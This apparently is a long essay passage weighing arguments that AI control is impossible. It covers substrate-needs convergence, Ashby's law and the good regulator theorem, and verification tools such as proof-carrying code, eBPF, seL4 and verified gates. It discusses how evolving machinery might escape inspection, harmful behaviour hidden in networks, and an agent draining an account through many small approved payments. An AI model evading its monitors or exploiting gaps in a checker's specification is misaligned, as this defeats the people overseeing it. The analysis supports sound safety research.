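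5. *Constrain the behaviour.* The controller can send only so many corrections, and each one arrives after a delay.

Landry calls the impossibility "over-determined" because he thinks all five requirements for safety fail, when one failure would be enough to rule it out. His reasons come from physics and from mathematics, including Rice's theorem.

He argues, though, that nobody can *always* do most of the tasks, or always know the inputs *completely*. A thermostat doesn't meet that standard either, yet it keeps the room warm. Ellen accepts that every method of control is incomplete, but argues that the gaps multiply from step to step.

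The steps' success rates do multiply within one round of the loop. If each of the five steps handles 90% of the harmful effects that reach it, only about 59% are successfully corrected. But the controller repeats the loop, and may catch effects it missed earlier. If the misses are random, ten rounds leave about one effect in 7,500 uncorrected, but if the same 41% escape every time, further rounds never help. The argument therefore depends on some harmful effects escaping systematically, and Landry and Ellen give evolution as the reason they would.

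### Substrate-needs convergence

Many writers on AI risk expect a capable system to seek resources because resources are useful for almost any goal. Landry and Ellen describe a process that does not depend on goals, which they call *substrate-needs convergence*. The substrate is the physical material the machinery is made of.

1. Hardware wears out. Fully autonomous machinery must therefore make its own replacement parts, which means running mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations.
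2. The new parts, and the programs copied onto them, are not all alike. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more copies of themselves.
3. Those variants become more common, even if nothing in the system planned or noticed it.
4. The conditions that help hardware to spread differ from those that people need. Melting silicon takes about 1,400 °C, for example, and finished hardware tolerates a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body does.
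5. Correction removes the harmful variants that it detects and leaves the ones that it misses. Uncorrected effects build up until people can no longer survive.

Ellen uses "code" for any stable arrangement that the machinery stores, including the shape of a circuit or a sensor. By this definition, even a single worldwide machine is a population, because its many parts carry different code and last for different lengths of time.

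Ellen uses *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, to show that something simple can redirect something far more capable. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cat urine and approach it, cats eat them, and the parasite reaches its next host. Ellen notes that the machine case differs because a parasite harms its host, whereas a variant that spreads through machinery might help the machinery grow. The safety mechanism that people had built in would then be the burden, and Ellen expects selection to remove it.

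Ellen argues that anyone who denies that such machinery would evolve has to assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever gains an advantage. This is a fair argument for some evolution, but it doesn't show how strong that evolution would be. Selection also needs inheritance, which is weak for much hardware. A chip with a random flaw doesn't pass it on, because the factory prints the next chip from the same master pattern. Ellen replies that hardware would be making hardware, so a change in the factory's own machines could alter everything they build. A worn cutting tool might indeed make every part slightly too wide, but this would drive evolution only if the wide parts also led to more tools worn in the same way.

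### Which premises are empirical

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024), written with help from Ellen, presents the argument as a chain of eight premises and a conclusion. The table below combines that version with Ellen's own.

| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| The machinery maintains and reproduces itself without people | Part of the definition. Whether anyone will build it is empirical |
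| It never stops learning | Part of the definition. How much of it has to keep changing is empirical |
| Some variants of its parts leave more copies than others | Empirical, and very probably true to some degree |
| The variants that spread create conditions deadly to people | Empirical |
| No controller can correct enough of their effects | A limit in principle, according to Landry and Ellen. Critics treat it as an empirical question of degree |
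| The process has centuries in which to run | A choice of time span. How fast the process would go is empirical |

Ellen doubts that the first premise will come true soon, and wrote in July 2025 that nobody would develop fully autonomous AI within the next few years. Ellen also relays an argument by Igor Krawczuk that companies may never develop it, because the supply chains would cost too much, an owner can't lay off machines in a recession, and human workers adapt to surprises unusually well.

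Little calculation supports Ellen's claim that extinction would take at most hundreds of years. Ellen reasons that machines copy code in milliseconds and rebuild parts within weeks, but leaves estimating the rate to others. The only quantitative argument in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* is about energy. The paper claims that technology's energy use has followed one exponential curve for about 1,000 years, and that if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years.

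The forecast can't be right as stated. Heating the surface that much would take roughly 100,000 times as much power as people use today, so energy use would have to grow by about 3% a year for 400 years. If it had grown at that rate for the past 1,000 years, all of humanity would have started with a few watts, less than one LED bulb uses. The forecast is also about growth in general, so it would apply equally to an economy without AI.

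Ellen and readers of Petillo's post both identify the premise about control as the crux. Writers who defend this premise or similar claims often draw on two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

### Requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose a dial can point up, right, down or left, and starts at up. A disturbance turns it clockwise by zero, one, two or three quarter-turns. A controller sees what happened and then adds some quarter-turns of its own. The table gives the dial's final position.

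| Disturbance | Controller adds 0 | Adds 1 | Adds 2 | Adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 quarter-turns | up | right | down | left |
| 1 quarter-turn | right | down | left | up |
| 2 quarter-turns | down | left | up | right |
| 3 quarter-turns | left | up | right | down |

A controller that can only add 0 has to accept all four final positions. If it can add 0 or 1, it can reduce them to two, up and down, by adding 1 after an odd number of quarter-turns. Only a controller with all four responses can always bring the dial back to up. In general, with *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, the number of different outcomes is at least *D*/*R*. In logarithms,

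log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses).

People who apply the law to AI reason that a superintelligence can do far more things than its overseers can respond to, so the overseers can't hold it to a chosen outcome. But the law depends on no position appearing twice in the same column of the table. Suppose the controller also has a spring that snaps the dial back to up from any position. That one response deals with all four disturbances, and it would deal with four million. Similarly, a switch that cuts a computer's power stops the computer no matter which program it is running.

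Overseers also rarely need one exact outcome. If only "down" is dangerous, a controller that can add 0 or 1 quarter-turns can always avoid it. It adds 1 when two quarter-turns would leave the dial pointing down, so that the dial points left, and otherwise does nothing.

Landry and Ellen could answer that self-sustaining machinery spread over the whole planet has no single off switch, and that people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Both points are reasonable, but neither follows from Ashby's law, and whether they hold depends on what people build.

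### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ashby proved the good regulator theorem in 1970. In their set-up, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator chooses a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The measure is entropy, −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The proof then runs as follows:

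1. Suppose that in some state *s* the regulator sometimes chooses *r*₁ and sometimes *r*₂, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. Moving all the probability onto one of the two responses would lower the entropy, because entropy is concave: a mixture has more of it than at least one of the pure choices. The regulator was therefore not optimal.
3. Suppose instead that *r*₁ and *r*₂ lead to the same outcome. Then always choosing *r*₁ changes nothing and is simpler.
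4. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response for each state, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of the system, but the theorem doesn't require the regulator to simulate anything. For the dial, *h* is a list of four entries, one of which is "after one quarter-turn, add three". For the dial with the spring, *h* can give the same response to every state, so the "model" contains no information about the disturbance.

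It isn't about safety either. A controller that always leaves the dial pointing down counts as optimal, since the outcome is perfectly predictable.

*The Verification Gap*, a forum post about the limits of AI safety, lists this theorem among results that it says prove absolute control is impossible, and adds that effective safety checks need to be as complex as the systems they oversee. The theorem supports neither statement. It describes successful regulators, so it can't show that regulation fails. It also allows *h* to give the same response to millions of different states, so a regulator doesn't have to be as complex as the system it regulates.

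### Correction against selection

The cybernetic results don't settle the central question. Ellen's more distinctive claim is that selection works against any corrections people make. *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025) argues that a control algorithm runs only in the digital parts of the machinery, whereas evolution runs through every physical interaction the machinery has. Control therefore can't beat evolution everywhere, Ellen argues, even if evolution is the less intelligent process. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen responds to friends who say that engineers could easily design a better algorithm than natural selection. Ellen grants that they are right about algorithms, but replies that evolution is a physical process and isn't confined to the code inside a computer.

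However, control only has to succeed against the variants that would kill people. Suppose a harmful variant leaves 3% more copies per generation than its rivals, and inspectors find and remove 10% of its copies each generation. Its share of the population is then multiplied by about 1.03 × 0.9, or 0.927, each generation, so it shrinks. If new mutations add one part in a million per generation, the share settles at about 14 in a million, even though the variant keeps its reproductive advantage.

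If inspectors can't recognise the variant at all, it grows from one in a million to half the population in about 470 generations, which would take 36 years if the machinery replaced its parts every four weeks. Ellen objects to calculations that assume a constant advantage, because a variant's effect depends on its surroundings. This is true, but it also means nobody can assume a harmful variant will keep spreading.

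Imperfect inspection can produce such undetectable variants. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* (2026) reports that researchers in evolutionary biology and AI also worry that any imperfect attempt to control how AI systems reproduce will select for traits that help them escape. Ellen adds that people can hide a harmful response in a neural network so well that finding it is computationally infeasible.

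A variant that is hard to find in the code may still be easy to notice by its effects. Machinery that threatened everyone's survival would have to change the air, the water, the temperature or something else that people depend on. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are the easy cases, and that countless subtler conditions matter too. The reply would be stronger with an example of a change that would kill everyone and nobody could measure in time. A more serious difficulty for the critics is that people might measure the change and still be unable to stop the machinery.

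One critic defended error correction by pointing to semiconductor factories, where failures happen constantly but don't accumulate until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems detect and fix them. Ellen answered that these factories depend on living workers and a wider economy of living suppliers, so a factory that killed too many people would shut down. Machinery that didn't need people would lack that restraint, leaving only deliberate control. This is a good answer because it identifies what full autonomy would remove, but it doesn't establish that deliberate control would be too weak to replace it.

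Another reader commented on Petillo's post that the argument assumes "an incompetent superintelligence", one that never devotes enough effort to watching its own parts. Petillo replied that allocating effort better can't help with a task that is categorically impossible. But this reply assumes the task is impossible, which is the point in dispute. Elsewhere in the post, Petillo compares harmful variants to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses, and treats it as a question of likelihood whether an AI would suppress its variants better or worse than the body does. If that is a question of likelihood, then the premise about control is one too.

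Ellen also argues against relying on an AI controller. To keep up, the controller would have to be learning machinery that maintains itself, so it would need its own controller, and so on without end. This regress rules out a controller that nobody needs to check, but not several controllers that check one another, or a controller whose safety-critical part is fixed and small while other parts learn. In Ellen's view, such a design would give up some of the adaptability that full autonomy requires. How much is another empirical question.

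### Breeding and going feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), examine a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. They reply that selection produces whatever the selector rewards. Farmers have bred animals for docility, and companies that choose which AI systems to copy can select for it in the same way. The more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They still agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed freely.

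Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026), between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They disagree with Boudry mainly about timing. Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the dangerous scenario is further off than they suggest. Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage.

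All these writers treat the danger as avoidable. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller's team recommends "absolute and complete" centralised human control over how AI systems reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a test that regulators could use to determine when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need such control.

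Landry and Ellen's argument applies only to machinery outside this control, since fully autonomous machinery by definition reproduces without people. The argument could be right about such machinery without showing that people cannot keep controlling how AI systems reproduce, as a breeder does. Landry and Ellen would not count this against their argument, because they advise never building fully autonomous machinery.

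### Logical or practical

The forum commenter who saw a practical difficulty rather than a logical barrier offered cattle in India as a counterexample. Most Hindus have refused to eat them for many centuries, although the meat would be useful, so the commenter concluded that a more intelligent species can restrain itself for a very long time. Ellen answered that comparisons with present-day societies leave out what is special about self-sufficient machinery. The commenter also pointed out that machines could expand into the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that a population doesn't decide things together, so even if some machines left, those that stayed would avoid the effort of leaving and keep spreading on Earth.

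That response is plausible for an uncoordinated population, but to show that control is logically impossible, it would have to prove that coordination must fail, and it doesn't. Ellen also tells the commenter, more persuasively, that even if control is unachievable only in practice, that is reason enough to restrict AI development.

### The missing proof

A commenter on Petillo's post asked for a link to the proof that control must fall short. Ellen gave none, explaining that the reasoning uses an unfamiliar analytical language and that most people dismiss it before understanding it. Ellen added that readers would need to put in at least a fifth of the time Ellen spends explaining it to them. New proofs can take experts years to accept, but until other people can check the steps, outsiders can judge only the informal version, and several of its premises are empirical.

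*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a project that Ellen leads, acknowledges that nobody has proved the claim with a theorem in mathematical notation. Landry had worked out the reasoning in computer programs and his own precise prose, which other researchers can't readily verify. The plan was to turn the reasoning into mathematics with the help of Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the long-term future, and to draft at least one paper by the following April.

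No such paper seems to have appeared by December 2026. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* announced a June 2025 meeting at the University of Louisville and listed Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy among the participants. The following month, Ellen wrote that Landry and Sandberg had meant to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop but were distracted by other discussions. The field's own index, on another copy of the *Limits to Control* page, lists ten forum posts, the newest from August 2025, and no formal paper.

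Sandberg's outline of the planned model is still the clearest guide to what a proof might look like. It represents the AI by functions with binary values and rates each function by the size of the circuit needed to compute it and by its "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly it mixes information. A function that copies its input to its output does no mixing, while a cryptographic hash function mixes so thoroughly that changing one digit of the input changes about half the digits of the output. The question is how complex and hashy a system can be before a controller with limited resources can no longer keep the system's output within a desired set.

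A theorem of this kind would be worth having, but someone would still need to measure how closely real machinery resembles a hash function in the respects that matter for survival. Even a perfect hash function is predictable in some ways. SHA-256, for example, scrambles its input beyond recognition, but its output is always 256 bits long.

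## The opposing case: designers choose which program to build

SHA-256 always outputs 256 bits because its designers wrote it to. They only needed a reason to believe this about the program they chose, not a way to predict what every possible program would do. People who think the theorems are compatible with safe AI start from this difference between judging all programs and choosing one.

CSER made this argument in February 2021, after the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues attracted a lot of press coverage. CSER replied that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for judging arbitrary programs, but engineers reason about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

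CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs as subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so in principle designers could build a system that surpasses humans at all their routine tasks without ever running an arbitrary subroutine.

This second point is less convincing now than the first, because coding agents routinely write and run programs, including programs that users give them. But the example of the factory computer with the fenced robot arm shows that designers can safely let a system run arbitrary programs as subroutines if they prevent the results from triggering anything dangerous.

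CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. It doesn't claim that AI systems will be easy to predict in practice.

### A particular program can still be out of reach

Choosing one program doesn't guarantee that anyone can prove what it does. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) constructs a machine with 7,910 states that presumably runs forever. The paper shows that ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can't prove that the machine runs forever, assuming that a somewhat stronger set of axioms is consistent.

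A simpler machine illustrates the idea by listing the theorems of ZFC and halting if it finds a contradiction. It runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the machine runs forever. Yedidia and Aaronson used fewer states by instead testing the mathematician Harvey Friedman's statement about graphs.

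Yedidia and Aaronson's machine limits CSER's reply only mildly, because anyone who accepts a suitable stronger axiom can prove that the machine never halts. Yedidia and Aaronson also had to develop a new programming language and several tricks for saving states to make the machine this small. That fits CSER's remark that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

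### The Riemann program

For most of its history, a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis looked as hopeless to certify as the Goldbach program. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line. A program can't check infinitely many points directly, but in 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when a simple inequality holds for every whole number *n* above 1:

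σ(*n*) < *H*ₙ + exp(*H*ₙ) ln(*H*ₙ)

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3. The program tests *n* = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and halts if the inequality fails.

Yedidia and Aaronson built a 5,372-state Turing machine that uses a different test and halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) cites a later version with 744 states and a 25-state machine for Goldbach's conjecture.

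On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is a library of 17 million lines written for the proof checker Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the formal statement of what it proves.

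The Riemann program therefore never halts. To certify a specific version of it, a gatekeeper needs the Lean proof, a proof of Lagarias's theorem, and a proof that the program's code tests his inequality. People can supply the last proof too. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* reports that the construction of the 25-state Goldbach machine has been verified in Lean.

Halting is still undecidable in general, but Alpöge and Claude answered the question for one program and its close relatives, which is all that someone who wants to run that program needs to know.

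People can rely on the proof without understanding it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet follow all of its arguments. Several independently written checkers accepted it, and two of them have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug.

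### Building from proved parts

Designers could choose to build AI systems whose properties are easy to prove. Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and developed it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and recommend building alignment into the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards.

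In this approach, designers start with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Anything they build from a finite number of these parts also has the property. These provably aligned machines form an *enumerable* set, meaning a program could list them one by one without end.

For example, suppose the property is that every output lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying or averaging two such numbers always gives a number in that range, but adding them may not. A designer who only multiplies and averages can combine a million parts and still be sure that the final output lies between 0 and 1.

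For alignment, Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written a *judge*. This is a computable function that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable and "false" if it isn't. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, which designers know in advance and can use as a fallback. Any model that always halts can then become an aligned system in three steps:

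1. Run the model on the input.
2. Give the input and the model's output to the judge.
3. Release the output if the judge approves it, and otherwise release the fallback.

The model has to halt because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and its software cuts it off after a set number of tokens. But an agent's software calls the model repeatedly and might never stop. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

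They also suggest a utility function with a penalty that grows as the system runs and eventually exceeds any possible reward. Unlike a counter, which works whatever the system's goals are, this would stop only a system that really maximises that function, and training may not produce one.

Melo and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. Pérez-Acle's program, which simulates a Turing machine for *n* steps on input *n*, can be changed to give an unacceptable output where it originally looped forever. The changed program halts on every input, but it is aligned exactly when the Turing machine never halts, so no checker can decide alignment for all programs of this kind. Checking becomes a finite task, though possibly an enormous one, if the inputs have a maximum length, as they do in Melo and colleagues' own example of a neural network.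 The same is true if the counter allows the same maximum number of steps for every input, because the program can then read only a limited amount of its input.

The judge also needs to receive enough of the agent's history. If it checks each payment separately and approves any below £100, an agent can empty an account with a thousand approved payments. A judge that receives the whole history can add them up. Melo and colleagues allow for a judge that receives context, but a judge becomes harder to write as the context it has to weigh grows.

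### What a gatekeeper has to admit

Even with a perfect definition of safety, a gatekeeper can't recognise every safe program, as Pérez-Acle proved with the program that each rulebook omits. His admission theorem shows what is still possible. It uses three sets of programs:

- *P* contains the programs the gatekeeper is permitted to admit because they are safe.
- *O*, which is part of *P*, contains the programs the gatekeeper is obliged to admit.
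- *A* contains the programs the gatekeeper actually admits.

A gatekeeper meets all its obligations and admits nothing forbidden when *A* includes everything in *O* and nothing outside *P* (*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*). Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some decidable set lies between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper is allowed to leave some programs without a verdict, a confirmable set between them is enough.

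This holds because a gatekeeper can use such a set as its admission list, and the programs that any successful gatekeeper admits form such a set.

The theorem matters because people choose *O*. If they require the gatekeeper to admit every safe program, then *A* has to equal *P*, which is impossible for the rule against a forbidden operation. A much smaller *O* can also be impossible to satisfy, such as the set of all safe cases of *HaltHarm*, because admitting one would confirm that its machine never halts. But if *O* contains only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can check them by inspecting their code.

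Crude lists can leave out many acceptable programs. Pérez-Acle examined all the machines in a class of small machines with three, four and five states, which are simple enough to classify exactly. His simplest list for the safety rule admits only machines that don't contain the forbidden operation. It admitted no unsafe machines, but it covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of machines that publish nothing covered 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. The lists missed the other machines because they were crude, not because of undecidability, so a better list could include them.

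### Two gatekeepers for the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and an error in it can crash the whole computer or expose every user's data. Linux still lets people load small programs called eBPF programs into its kernel, for example to filter network traffic, but a verifier examines each program first.

The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes two stages. The verifier first rejects programs with loops or with instructions that can never run. It then follows every possible path through the program, simulating each instruction and recording what kind of value each register (a small storage slot in the processor) would hold. Suppose register R1 holds a pointer, or memory address. If the program copies R1 to R2, the verifier records that R2 holds a pointer too. If the program instead sets R2 to R1 + R1, the verifier records an ordinary number, because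 the sum of two addresses isn't a valid address, and rejects any later attempt to use R2 to read memory.

Newer versions accept loops if the verifier can establish that they end. The verifier rejects a program if it hasn't finished checking it after a million instructions, so it always reaches a verdict. In Pérez-Acle's terms, its admission list is decidable and omits some safe programs. Programmers tolerate this because they can usually rewrite a rejected program. For example, if the verifier can't establish that a program stays inside a table, the programmer adds a line that checks the position before each read.

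The verifier's own correctness is less certain. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had fully proved it sound. Researchers had verified parts of it, such as the code that tracks the range of values a variable can take, but the verifier has many features and changes with every release. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul exploited an error in the verifier's handling of 32-bit numbers to gain full control of a Linux computer at a hacking contest.

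*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee applied to kernel extensions in 1996, transfers the hard work to the program's author:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy.
2. A fixed procedure turns the policy and the program's code into a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
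4. The kernel works out the formula again from the code and checks that the proof is valid.

The kernel doesn't have to trust the program's author and only has to check a proof, which is much easier than finding one. The list of programs it can admit is confirmable, and it includes every program whose safety somebody can prove in the chosen logic. In principle, even the Riemann program could be admitted if it came with its 17 million lines of proof. *Keel* (2026) combines the two approaches by running a verified checker for proof-carrying eBPF programs inside the kernel.

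### What proofs about software have cost

Until recently, the main practical objection to proving software correct was the amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as formally specified. Writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof ran to around 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only about six person-years of proof.

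At a rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving 30 million lines of code correct would take about 38,000 person-years, and Linux is larger than that. Engineers have therefore mostly verified small components that a lot depends on. One example, listed in Lean's timeline for 2025, is SampCert, a verified library for adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Amazon uses it in a service that lets companies analyse their combined data.

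The results have held up well. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. They also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler whose core has been formally verified. They found errors in its unverified parts, but none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler.

AI is now changing how much work formal proofs take. Early in 2025, models were poor at proofs about programs. On Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model tested at release wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but a valid proof for only 3.6% on its first attempt. Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof in about six weeks at the end of 2026, and it is about 85 times as long as the original seL4 proof. Scientific American reported another large Lean proof in September 2026, when OpenAI's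 model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down.

These proofs are about mathematics, but Lean can also check proofs about software, as SampCert shows. A proof about a program is usually long and tedious but needs little of the originality that the Riemann hypothesis required, so there is good reason to expect the work of proving things about software to fall sharply. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help anyone decide what to prove, however.

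### Programs that nobody wrote

The designers of a language model choose its architecture and training method, but not its weights. Training adjusts these billions of numbers, step by step, until the outputs score well. CSER's engineers reason about code they have written, so they are in a better position than people who have to reason about weights found by training.

Networks built with Melo and colleagues' method automatically finish running, because every layer consists of additions, multiplications and other simple operations that always finish. The method doesn't guarantee harmlessness in the same way, since no one has found a set of simple operations that preserves harmlessness and can also be used to build a capable model.

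Searching isn't a problem if people can check what it finds. Claude found much of the Riemann proof using a network that nobody has verified, and mathematicians accept the proof because it came in a form they could check. An AI could also write an ordinary program together with a proof about it, and people could then use the program instead of the network. This works for tasks such as scheduling trains, where a conventional program is good enough. But nobody knows how to write a conventional program that summarises a legal dispute as well as a language model does, which is why people train networks for such tasks.

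Another option is to verify the trained network itself, at a cost that grows steeply with its size.

### Writing down "harm"

Somebody also has to state what the proof should establish, and even simple specifications can be wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and a proof checker will confirm it. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A person writing the program would have known that without being told, but an automated search for any program that meets the specification might well return the empty list. Gaps in a specification therefore become more dangerous as AI writes more of the code.

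The Riemann hypothesis is short and mathematicians agree on what it means, so it was easy to specify by comparison. The reviewers still checked separately that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis, because a proof of the wrong statement would not have settled it.

No such statement exists for "causes no harm". Melo and colleagues say that writing the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and they leave it to others. Pérez-Acle describes his forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm".

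Defenders of verification answer that useful specifications can be much narrower. Engineers can prove that an agent never writes outside one folder, never spends more than £100 a day and never contacts anyone who isn't on a list. Each of these rules is precise and completely prevents some harms. An agent that obeys all three can still give someone on the list bad medical advice. Adding more rules reduces the remaining harm, but nobody knows how to show that a given set of rules covers everything that matters.

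### The world outside the proof

A proof about code also relies on assumptions about whatever the code runs on and acts on. The first proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the assumption about the compiler but not the one about the hardware.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors. The processors blocked the forbidden reads, as documented. But they used the data in further computations before blocking the reads, which left traces a program could detect by timing its later memory accesses. A proof based on the documented behaviour could not have revealed the leak, because the documentation didn't describe these side effects. The seL4 developers had to add a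 workaround for the affected machines.

For an AI agent, the assumptions extend much further. A proof that a program never opens a valve more than halfway protects people only if the pipe can withstand the resulting pressure. Melo and colleagues' judge checks the system's inputs and outputs, but not what happens afterward. To rule out harm, it would need to include a model of each output's effects. An engineer can write that model on a page for a valve, but nobody can write one for an agent that advises a government.

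Verification is still useful when the model of the world is imperfect, because a proof gives designers a specific list of assumptions to check instead of a vague worry. If a verified valve controller causes an accident, investigators know that one of the assumptions was false, and they can test the pipe, the sensor and the processor in turn. Designers can also choose assumptions that hold by a wide margin, for example by using a pipe that withstands ten times the pressure the pump can produce.

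### A small verified gate around an unverified model

All three objections are weaker if nobody has to verify the AI model. Designers can treat the model as untrusted, let it propose actions, and have a small verified program check each one before it takes effect. Melo and colleagues' judge with its fallback is one example. The forum post *the oracle problem has a reduction* argues for the same design, and argues that it makes the model's internal state irrelevant because the program checks only whether a proposal meets the specification.

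The check of the Riemann proof used this design under almost ideal conditions. Claude's contribution could have contained any number of errors. The reviewers allowed for malicious code in the files, so they checked a copy that couldn't run anything. The checkers are tiny compared with the proof. The specification was short, a bad proof could do no damage before it was checked, and rejecting it would have lost nothing but time.

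Few real tasks meet all these conditions, and a safe fallback is often the hardest to provide. In an insulin pump, for example, an AI model might propose each dose while a verified gate blocks any dose above a limit. Giving no insulin is a safe fallback for half an hour, but it can kill a patient with type 1 diabetes within days. The gate therefore also needs an alarm, or a simple backup program that can keep the patient stable on its own.

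A gate also works only if nothing can go around it. Verified kernels can provide this protection by keeping one part of a computer from interfering with another. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter on one such kernel, seL4. Professional attackers received full control of the part that ran the camera but couldn't use it to reach the systems that flew the aircraft. The isolation held even though the engineers hadn't verified the camera's software.

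The forum post claims more than this design can deliver. It makes the fair point that "the halting problem is irrelevant for bounded domains", but it also claims that the actions of real AI agents belong to such domains. An agent may have only 20 permitted commands, yet if one of them is "send an email", the possible consequences have no comparable bound. A gate can easily check the address, the length and the number of emails sent that day. But nobody has a specification for whether the text will mislead its reader, which depends on language and people.

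Developers filter text with trained classifiers. Melo and colleagues describe these as practical versions of their judge but acknowledge that they come with no provable guarantee, so the filter is another unverified network. Designers can still put a verified limit on how many emails the agent sends in an hour. That limit holds whatever the agent writes, and it gives people time to notice a harmful message before the agent sends thousands more.

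## Whether finite machines escape the theorems

The halting theorem is about programs with unlimited time and memory. No real computer has either, and even a data centre has a fixed amount of memory. People who doubt that the theorems matter for real AI often point this out, and they are right that every yes-or-no question about a finite machine is decidable in principle. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could carry out the procedures that decide these questions.

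### Why a finite machine must repeat itself

Suppose a machine has *m* bits of memory, counting everything that can affect what it does next, including its current place in the program. It then has at most 2ᵐ states. If it is deterministic and receives no input while it runs, each state determines the next. Within 2ᵐ steps it must return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same sequence of states forever.

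A checker can therefore find out whether the machine will ever perform a forbidden operation by running it for 2ᵐ steps. If the operation hasn't happened by then, it never will. For a machine that does receive input, the checker can draw an arrow from each state to every state that some input could lead to, and then search for a path from the starting state to a forbidden one. This search also ends, because the number of states is finite. Pérez-Acle used graph algorithms of this kind to classify his small machines, including all 5,153,632 with five states.

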